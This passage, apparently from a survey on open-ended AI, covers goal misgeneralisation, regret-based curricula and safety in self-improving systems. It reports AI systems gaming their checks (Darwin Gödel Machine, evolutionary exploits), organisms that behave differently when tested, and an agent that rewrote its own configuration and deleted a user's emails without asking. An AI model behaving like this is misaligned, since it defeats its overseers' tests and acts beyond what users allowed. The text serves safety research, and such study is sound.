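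Researchers can ask people to rate novelty and learnability, train a prediction program on the artifacts as they appear, or use a large pretrained model as the observer. ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), which Akarsh Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the last approach. It runs a simulation, takes pictures at intervals and uses a model trained on images and captions to turn each picture into a list of numbers. A simulation scores higher the more its pictures differ, on average, from the most similar earlier ones.

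Kumar and colleagues used this score to rank all 262,144 rules in a family of grid worlds where each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Conway's Game of Life, which people have long valued for its variety, ranked in the top 5 per cent. Static scores poorly because the model represents different screens of static similarly. The score avoids some of the problems of the formal definition, but a slide show of unrelated photographs would still score well. It also covers only a fixed number of pictures and only the differences that the model has learned to represent.

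In later work, models also help steer the search. In ASAL++, a 2025 extension, a second model looks at a simulation's history and proposes what it should turn into next. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that choose which images to continue. If the model that steers the search also judges the results, its preferences affect both what the system produces and how well it scores. A different model or a group of people would give a more independent judgement.

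### Objections to measuring at all

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that trying to quantify open-endedness is misguided, because every measure assumes a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. They prefer to study the mechanisms that produce new behaviour. Their article, which Channon and colleagues summarise, examines a simulated chemistry in which molecules evolve defences against parasites. Stepney and Hickinbotham start with general statistics of the kind Bedau developed, then design new measures for the particular innovations they find.

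Stepney and Hickinbotham's argument is strong against measures that use a fixed list of features, such as POET's original terrain settings. It is weaker against ANNECS, which depends on how agents perform and not on what a course looks like. But even ANNECS assumes that the system produces environments with a clear test for success, so it would have nothing to count if the system started producing something else. Hughes and colleagues disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and consider measurement both possible and important. The two positions are compatible in practice, since a general measure can show that something changed and a specific one can help explain what.

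No general test can determine whether a system is open-ended by Sigaud and colleagues' definition. Given any program P, one can build a system that prints the next whole number at every step while P is running and repeats its last number once P stops. For an observer who counts every different number as new, this system is open-ended only if P never stops. A general test for open-endedness would therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do. Watching a run for longer doesn't settle the question either, because P could stop at the next step.

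*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) calls a system open-ended if its complexity always eventually exceeds its present level. On many measures, a program that prints every possible string of symbols in order meets this condition, so the paper adds a stricter version in which complexity must not fall back much along the way. Using measures that treat random strings as simple, it proves that a computable system can meet the stricter version only if its behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no program can always work out which of the system's future states will be the complex ones.

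The theorem doesn't rule out such systems, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues describe one that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin first proposed. But the theorem assumes a system with infinitely many possible states. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle every deterministic program that runs on one without outside input must eventually stop or repeat itself. For an actual run, it is more useful to know how long new things will keep appearing, which the theorem doesn't cover.

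## Checking that trained agents pursue the intended goal

Measures of open-ended progress can show that a system keeps producing new levels and that its agents keep solving them, but not which goal the agents have learned. Suppose a designer trains a simulated mouse in mazes and rewards it only for reaching the cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, a mouse that has learned to go to that corner gets almost as much reward as one that has learned to go to the cheese. If the designer then moves the cheese, the mouse that learned to go to the corner can still find its way through the maze, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

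This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the intended one in training. DeepMind (2022) contrasts it with specification gaming, where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward. A robot might do this by pushing bricks against a solid block that was meant to be a bin. The mouse's reward is correct in every maze, but the mouse still learns the wrong goal.

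### Coins, lines and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, using modified Procgen games. In one experiment, agents trained on CoinRun levels where the obstacles varied but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to handle varied obstacles, but their training levels didn't distinguish getting the coin from running right. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

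Other agents learned different proxies. One that had trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Another trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key.

In CoinRun, the policy and the value function failed in different ways. The value function gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, leaving the position its value function rated highest.

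Teachers that use the value function to score levels can miss an agent that pursues the wrong goal. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a coin but runs past it, its value function may still predict a high reward. Positive value loss counts only results that beat the prediction, so it would probably rank such a level low even though the agent's true regret there is large.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. They test whether a policy that aims at some goal explains the agent's path better than a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The definition also requires the agent's reward to be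 low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it never specifies how low.

### When ignoring the cheese counts as near-optimal

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study what happens when training does include levels that separate the two goals, but only rarely. They define two kinds of level:

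- A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is one, because the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese.
- A level is **C-distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the true goal.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. Theorem 1 covers training on a fixed distribution, as in domain randomisation. If α is no larger than ε, at least one policy within ε of the best training return pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

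Suppose every maze is solvable and a mouse gets 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. A perfect mouse averages 1 and a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training may stop with the corner mouse. If the cheese is in the corner in only 10 per cent of mazes after deployment, this mouse averages 0.10.

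Raising the share of distinguishing mazes to 5 per cent rules out the corner mouse, which would now average 0.95. But a mouse that finds the cheese in only 60 per cent of those mazes would still pass, since it loses just 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 on average. If it does equally well on distinguishing mazes after deployment, it will miss the cheese 36 per cent of the time overall.

The theorem shows only that training can end with the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the true goal or that offer more frequent reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, observed something like this in a grid world where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left at random. Then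 it headed reliably for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. The agent therefore learned the shortcut before the true goal, even though most episodes penalised the shortcut, and stopping training early would have left it in place.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that early goals can also survive later training. They trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in mazes, then trained 96 of them on a second target. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents valued the second target's new feature much less. This suggests that levels distinguishing the intended goal from a proxy help more early in a curriculum, before the agent has settled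 on the proxy.

### Why a regret-maximising teacher helps

Training doesn't correct a mouse that always goes to the corner, because the mazes it fails are too rare to lower its average reward much. A teacher that chooses levels to maximise regret can pick those mazes however rare they are. The mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is anywhere else, so this teacher picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. On those mazes the mouse gets no reward until it learns to look for the cheese.

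By Theorem 2, if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its return is within ε of the best on any deployment distribution over the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable regret is zero, and a policy with ε = 0.02 has a regret of at most 0.02 on any mixture of levels. The corner mouse has a regret of 1, so it doesn't meet this bound. The result doesn't depend on the share α or require knowing the proxy goal in advance.

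The guarantee still holds with an imperfect teacher, but it weakens from 0.02 to 0.07 if the teacher finds levels whose regret is within 0.05 of the true maximum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution is an approximate minimax regret policy.

The guarantee can disappear when the agent can't see the whole level. In the T-maze example from Beukman and colleagues, the irreducible regret of 1 loosens the bound for ordinary mazes by 1. This is more than the reward available in those mazes, so the theorem gives no useful bound for them.

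Having the teacher choose levels that minimise the agent's return, instead of levels that maximise regret, does not protect against the agent learning the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the task with the cheese in the corner. For most training mixtures, about 80 per cent of the levels that the teacher stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels from the generator. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

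### Three grid worlds

The researchers tested the theory in three environments, each with a mouse in a 13 by 13 maze that it can see in full.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
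| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The experiments compared domain randomisation with robust PLR and ACCEL. ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the training distribution, with 0 and 100 per cent as baselines. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

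Each regret-based method was tested with two estimates of regret. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return on a level from the highest return ever achieved there. The oracle estimate instead uses the best possible return, found by solving the level by computer.

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods found it reliably when only 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some coped with even fewer. Domain randomisation needed 10 per cent. The regret-based methods did better because distinguishing levels were far more common among their stored levels than in the training distribution. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust combination. It worked in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. Every other regret-based method failed when the share was too low.

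Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that the failures came from pursuing the wrong goal, not from a lack of skill. The failing agents did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried many more keys than they could use. In a more detailed check, the team placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze and found that some of the better-trained agents still missed it in certain positions.

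The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run as domain randomisation in the two cheese environments, 80 minutes against 40. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers also trained agents with domain randomisation for up to 1.5 billion steps. These agents gradually stopped misgeneralising when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, but at lower shares they still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

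The size of the problem also depended on how the agent's observations encoded the dish's position. The main experiments encoded it six times to make the agent more likely to pursue the dish. With a single copy, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. The 1 per cent threshold is therefore specific to this set-up, just as the 2 per cent figure is specific to CoinRun.

### Biased regret in Keys and Chests

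In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The estimate assumes that the agent has at some point come close to the best possible return on a level, but an agent that is collecting keys rarely gets that close by chance when there are only three chests.

Suppose a distinguishing level allows a return of 2.8, but the agent averages 1.4 and its best return so far is 1.5. Its true regret is 1.4, but the estimate, its best return minus its average, is only 0.1. On an ordinary level where it averages 2.2 and its best return is 2.6, the estimate is 0.4. The teacher therefore keeps the ordinary level and drops the one that would have corrected the agent. ACCEL did worse than robust PLR in this setting, probably because editing ordinary levels produces more of them.

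The same method worked with the oracle, so the fault lies in the regret estimate. The oracle results show what a better estimate could achieve, but the oracle for this game tries 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests on every level, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* calls exact regret intractable in complex environments.

### Reachable levels and correct rewards

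The method can't help if training never reaches a level where the intended goal and a wrong one call for different behavior. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, the training method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one outside the training levels.

Editing can sometimes create levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it avoided goal misgeneralisation even when the original training distribution contained no such levels. The designer still has to make the right feature editable. A generator that can redraw every wall in CoinRun but can't move the coin will never make a level that separates reaching the coin from reaching the end.

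If no such levels are available before deployment, an agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their analysis suggests that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, so it is difficult to detect from that state that the coin has moved.

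The reward must also be correct on the distinguishing levels, the unusual cases where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake. Suppose the designer has only pictured the cheese in the corner and writes a program that rewards the mouse for being in the corner. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the corner still gets full reward. Its measured regret is zero, so the teacher gets no signal that anything is wrong. The assumption that the reward is correct is weakest when a language model writes it, since the errors in the construction-site task came from a reward program written this way.

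### The same failure in language models

Published tests of whether regret-based training reduces goal misgeneralisation appear to be confined to grid worlds, but the failure also occurs in language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems where the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of the problems right. The same model trained on shuffled options chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right.

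Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut. Other models learned it but kept the underlying skill. In about 66 per cent of cases, as judged by another model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reasoned to the correct answer and then selected a wrong option.

Further training on shuffled problems repaired some models better than others. Afterwards, the models from two of the three training runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on 50 questions from other school and college subjects. The test is small, but the result fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist.

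Verifiable problems of this kind would be a good place to try regret-based training. The best possible score on each question is already known, so the teacher wouldn't have to estimate it from the agent's own attempts, as it did in Keys and Chests. The teacher would still need some questions where the right answer isn't A.

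## Predicting and steering a system that keeps changing

A test of an agent's goal applies only to the agent tested. An open-ended system keeps producing new agents and new tasks, so the result may not hold for later agents.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that designers influence an open-ended system only indirectly, and compare them to people who regulate an economy. In most machine learning, the training signal is close to what the designer wants. For example, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets conditions and guesses that they will lead to something good. Biological evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and one result was human intelligence. But evolved agents also have drives of their own. People like sugar because it once helped their ancestors survive,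 and many now eat too much of it.

Hughes and colleagues add that people can guide a system only if they understand what it produces. Once its artifacts become too complex, people can no longer give informed oversight, and the system stops being open-ended for them because they can't learn from it. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat safety measures as part of the minimum specification. They expect even a harmless system to need guidance, since one that explores all of mathematics could spend its time on obscure theorems.

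Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list seven risks: unpredictability, weak control, values that shift as the system changes, results that nobody can trace or reproduce, wasted computing, harm to society, and trade-offs between safety, speed and novelty. They want researchers to address them before open-ended systems are widely deployed.

### Does open-endedness imply unpredictability?

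Sheth and colleagues argue mainly from the novelty condition in the formal definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning always finds some later artifact harder to predict. They conclude that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, which makes harm harder to foresee.

This condition, however, describes an observer who has stopped watching. Under the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching predicts better. In the coin-toss slide show, someone who stops after picture 1 is almost certain to be wrong about picture 11, while someone who has watched through picture 10 is right half the time. The definition therefore limits forecasts made far in advance but leaves room for continuous monitoring.

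Meeting both conditions of the definition doesn't guarantee that monitoring will be accurate. Suppose the particle that drifts left and right at random could take steps that stay the same size, grow or shrink, so that step k has a length of 1, k or 1/k. The table gives the average squared error of the best forecast of its position in each version. All three versions meet both conditions.

| Forecast | Length 1 | Length k | Length 1/k |
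|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10, made after step 5 | 5 | 330 | 0.086 |
| Step 10, made after step 9 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Step 100, made after step 5 | 95 | 338,295 | 0.171 |
| Step 100, made after step 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |

When the steps grow, even an observer who sees every step makes larger and larger errors. When they shrink, a forecast made after step 5 has an expected error of at most 0.19, however far ahead the forecast is for. The definition alone doesn't determine which kind of system we have.

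Sheth and colleagues' derivation also infers a lower expected probability from a higher expected loss, which does not follow. If an observer always gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5, the average logarithmic loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half, the average loss rises to 0.86, but the average probability also rises, to 0.55. The argument still works if it is stated only in terms of loss.

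An artifact can be hard to predict without being harmful. Even if nobody can predict a chess program's next move, we can predict that it will be legal if the software rejects illegal moves. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment.

Monitoring also has to be frequent enough to catch changes soon after they happen. Sheth and colleagues describe reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent used for tasks such as managing email. One copy scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user didn't notice the change in behaviour for two weeks. Another began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. OpenClaw isn't open-ended in the formal sense, but an open-ended agent with the same access could cause the same problems.

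Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring predictability by running a system for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. Some features may recur even when the details differ, as parasites did in Tierra.

### Surprises in simulated evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results, chosen from 90 submissions. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead, they evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some added a somersault. Sims then let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

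Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria randomised the inputs, but organisms then evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some of them still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and removing any organism that would copy itself faster than its ancestors.

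Other surprises were valid solutions. A team used MAP-Elites to find gaits for a six-legged robot, sorting them into cells by how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The collection shows that people could usually explain the surprising behaviour once they looked at it. It can't show how often surprises happen, because people submitted their best stories and exploits that nobody noticed are missing. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, adds 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, and argues that today's more capable models can make the same failures worse.

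### A program that rewrites itself

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each change on coding problems instead. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
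2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the copy on ten problems, and on more if it does well.
4. Store the copy if it can still edit code.

The language model inside the agent stays fixed while the program around it changes, including the agent's tools and the way it works through a problem.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Newer models score much higher on their own, so the gains matter more than the final scores. The improvements also helped a different language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 59.5 per cent with the evolved program and 19.0 per cent with the original.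 Progress soon slowed when the agent writing the changes was kept fixed, and the system also did worse without the archive.

Nobody specified the new features in advance, but a programmer could understand them. They included viewing files by line and making several attempts before choosing the best. The archive records each agent's parent, so reviewers can trace each change. In a side experiment with a different target, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault. Such gaming was more common when agents could read the checking code.

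Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, also let the system edit the procedure that proposes improvements. They state that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. They fixed the parent rule to isolate the effect of the other changes, and the earlier team did so to save computing. Both teams therefore kept part of the selection process out of the agents' reach for reasons unrelated to safety, and the *Hyperagents* team has already run preliminary experiments that remove this limit.

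### How exploits spread

Evolutionary search can fill a population with copies of one exploit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five scoring programs and found that three accepted entries that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a scheduling problem, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all the same exploit. Rerunning a program doesn't always expose an exploit. In another task, one program gave the simulator false data about a network, and a second run reproduced the inflated score. Only a comparison with the real network revealed the error.

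*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a simpler failure in programs that decide what a language model keeps in its working memory. The evaluator never checked that the programs stayed within their memory budget. The researchers added the check, but in a later run they had to discard another inflated result and report a program from about 190 rounds earlier.

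Problems can also develop gradually. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) studied closed groups of AI agents that interact for a long time. Some agents at first refused dangerous requests and later agreed to them, describing the work as "academic exploration". These logged cases show that drift can happen, but not how often. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also found that safety decayed as agents changed their own models, memory, tools or workflows. Prompt instructions reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

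### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of safety, speed (the rate at which a system produces new artifacts) and novelty necessarily worsens the third. They argue for this trade-off but don't measure it. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public collection of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that collection. The example shows fast growth and weak security occurring together, but it includes no slower project for comparison and no measure of novelty.

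A system plausibly can't maximize all three at once, because checks take time. The stronger claim, that gains in two always reduce the third, is doubtful. When copies of one exploit fill a population, a check that removes them makes the results more trustworthy and leaves room for new programs. It may also save time. To test the claim, researchers could run the same system with different levels of checking and record the exploits, the useful new artifacts and the time taken.

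### Ways to steer

People can choose which results the search continues from, as Picbreeder's visitors did. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but that cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecology without solving the intended problem. The breeders chose the parents in every generation, while nobody could control the toads after their release. In one earlier experiment, combining human choice with novelty search made the search more efficient, but the combination's effect on safety is unknown. People also have limited attention and miss things. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. An AI critic caught common loopholes before each search began, but new ones still emerged, including an evolved program that changed the meaning of a list's length.

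Designers can also limit what the search may change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when a language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only small edits. The software has to enforce such a limit. In the memory experiments, the search tool marked the only part of the program that the model was supposed to edit, but didn't enforce that boundary for small edits. Sheth and colleagues suggest a broader limit that keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. Designers would then have to decide how to measure closeness, which is as difficult as deciding how to measure behaviour in novelty search. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing such methods by requiring a search to fill certain cells of a MAP-Elites grid without ever finding a good solution for a forbidden set of cells.

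A complexity budget, which is still a proposal, would cap how much artifacts can change from one generation to the next so that people can keep up. However, size is only a rough guide to how well people understand something. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two signals apart. It performed worse when he disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, because it relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between components.

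Sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated environments with strict time limits and limited network access, and its developers found no harmful behaviour. But a sandbox doesn't make the score correct, and an agent may behave differently outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple way to check for such differences, by training POET's walkers in one simulation and testing them in another with slightly different physics.

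Any of these measures can stop working as the system changes, so evaluation has to continue. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which compliance with safety rules falls by 1 per cent per generation, leaving about 60 per cent (0.99⁵⁰) after 50 generations. Real losses need not be so regular, but the example shows why the choice of baseline matters. An alarm set to go off when compliance drops by 5 per cent would never do so if it compared each generation with the previous one. If it compared each generation with the first, it would go off at generation 6. Ofria's final fix also made comparisons along the lineage.

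Sheth and colleagues propose overseers that evolve alongside the system, since a fixed test eventually misses new kinds of failure. Hughes and colleagues similarly want safety measures that grow stronger with each failure. A simpler version already exists in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), where a second AI agent reads the code of every program that passes evaluation, and the programs it flags can't become parents. This could stop one exploit from taking over a population, although the search might still find programs that fool the second agent. An overseer that kept learning would also need to be monitored.

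### The case against heavy constraints

Some researchers see open-ended search mainly as a way to make AI safer. It can red-team a model by generating varied attacks, so that developers find weaknesses before attackers do. Choosing training levels adaptively has also made agents more robust in rare situations and less prone to goal misgeneralisation. Sheth and colleagues agree that these benefits are real but argue that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The risk depends on what the search produces, since an agent with access to email can act immediately, while attack prompts have no effect until someone uses them.

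Others argue that constraints will either fail or remove the reason for using open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies, one where scientists share everything and one where a central agency decides what they study. The centrally directed society would probably discover much less, but the open one might publish a way to make weapons. They also suggest that it may be good for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, since humans now value things such as justice that don't serve reproduction. But humans are only one example, and other agents might develop values that people would reject.

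How much real progress a constraint prevents also depends on where it applies. Correcting a faulty score takes effort, but it removes only false progress. The elbow-walking robot would have passed a stricter test of whether it moved forward without using its feet, but a rule that allowed only gaits close to familiar ones would probably have excluded it.

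## Judging the claim that open-endedness leads to general intelligence

How much control over an open-ended search is worth giving up depends partly on what the search could produce. Some researchers expect it to lead to general intelligence, which roughly means ability across the range of tasks that people can do. They make three different claims:

- Open-ended search is one possible route to general intelligence.
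- It is the fastest route.
- Any superhuman intelligence must itself be open-ended.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Evolution, for example, supports the first claim but, if anything, counts against the second, because it took billions of years.

### The argument from evolution

Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2017 that open-endedness "could even be a path to AI, or the path to AI". They note that evolution produced human minds, and they argue that a process can be much simpler than its products. A brain has trillions of connections, but the process that produced it may be easier to describe or program. They also see no reason why nature should be the only open-ended system, just as birds are not the only things that fly.

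Stanley and colleagues also argue that open-endedness is part of human intelligence, and not only a way to produce it, because people invent new problems as well as solving existing ones.

Clune goes further in *AI-GAs* (2019), calling learning everything from scratch the only approach we can be certain will work, because it already has. But that certainty applies only to evolution on Earth, which had a whole planet to run on. A program can copy only some of evolution's ingredients, and Clune accepts that nobody knows which ones mattered. The artificial-life program Tierra had mutation and selection, and it still stopped producing new kinds of creature.

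The example may also mislead us about how likely evolution is to produce intelligence. Only intelligent beings can ask where intelligence came from, so we would find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced it even if that happened on only one planet in a billion. Earth therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it usually does. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this selection effect in 2012.

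Another objection is the amount of computation required. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed the equivalent of about 10⁴¹ computer operations. The research group Epoch AI puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so evolution used roughly five million billion times as much computation. Clune replies that researchers could work out what role environments played in evolution and reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude. But even a billionfold reduction would leave about five million times the computation used to train GPT-4.

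Starting from a language model, as Hughes and colleagues propose, could avoid much of this search, because the model has already learned a large part of human culture. It also weakens the argument from evolution, because the evolution that produced general intelligence on Earth did not begin with human knowledge.

### AI-generating algorithms

Clune compares two ways to build general AI. In the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then combine dozens or hundreds of them into one machine. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn as much of this as possible by itself. It rests on three "pillars":

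1. Learn the architecture, which is the layout of the neural network.
2. Learn the learning algorithm. AdA did a version of this when it learned to adapt to new tasks using only its memory.
3. Generate the learning environments, including their rewards.

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and least studied, and describes POET, which he helped develop, as a first step. He suggests rewarding the generator for environments where agents from earlier environments still have something to learn, but learn faster than agents that start from scratch. Requiring faster learning rules out puzzles with arbitrary rules.

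Jeff Clune thinks the AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) path is more likely to reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty. He cites the history of computer vision, where researchers spent years designing features such as edge detectors by hand, until networks that learned their own features began to outperform the hand-designed ones in 2012. He also argues that learned methods benefit more from growing computing power, and that small teams can start on an AI-GA now, whereas the manual approach would eventually need a project on the scale of the Apollo programme to fit the pieces together.

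The most capable systems since then don't fit either path well. Language models became broadly capable with a few building blocks and an enormous amount of human writing, without anyone assembling hundreds of modules. Clune had written that if a few simple principles turned out to be enough, that would vindicate the AI-GA approach. This makes his prediction hard to test, because a success with few building blocks would count in its favour even if people had designed the network, the learning algorithm and the tasks. People did design the transformer, the type of network behind these models, and the methods that train it.

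An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) doesn't have to be open-ended. Clune's example is an algorithm whose goal is to produce a system that passes the Turing test, which would stop once it succeeded. Conversely, an algorithm that endlessly invented new music would be open-ended but would never produce general AI.

### Exploration without end

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that the main limit on AI is now the data models learn from rather than how they learn. A fixed dataset goes out of date, and a fixed simulator can only teach what its designers put in. They want systems that keep searching for the data that would teach them most.

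Their definition of generality compares two agents on a set of tasks with a pass mark. Agent A is more general than agent B if A passes more tasks and does at least as well as B on every task that B passes. Suppose B can drive and cook, while A can cook as well as B, play chess, translate and solve mazes, but can't drive. Neither is more general than the other. If A learns to drive as well as B, A becomes more general.

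"General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration" defines an increasingly general intelligence as an agent that keeps becoming more general, and claims that one arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it. The "only if" half follows largely from the definition. With a list of n tasks, an agent can become more general at most n times, because each step must add at least one task to those it passes. Improving forever therefore requires an unlimited supply of tasks. But a system could match people at everything they do without improving forever.

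The "if" half is weaker because an agent that masters one new maze every day keeps becoming more general by this definition, yet never becomes more general than an agent that can drive a car. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended learning does not in itself imply general intelligence, and give the example of an agent that can do anything in Minecraft but can't be trusted to drive your car.

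Their solution is to keep the search close to tasks that matter to people, which they call grounding. Leaving out some detail, the score of a candidate task is

learning potential + a × (distance from tasks already found) − b × (distance from example tasks chosen by people),

where a and b are positive weights. The table uses made-up numbers for a virtual assistant, with both weights set to 1.

| Candidate task | Learning potential | Distance from tasks found | Distance from examples | Potential only | Potential and novelty | Full score |
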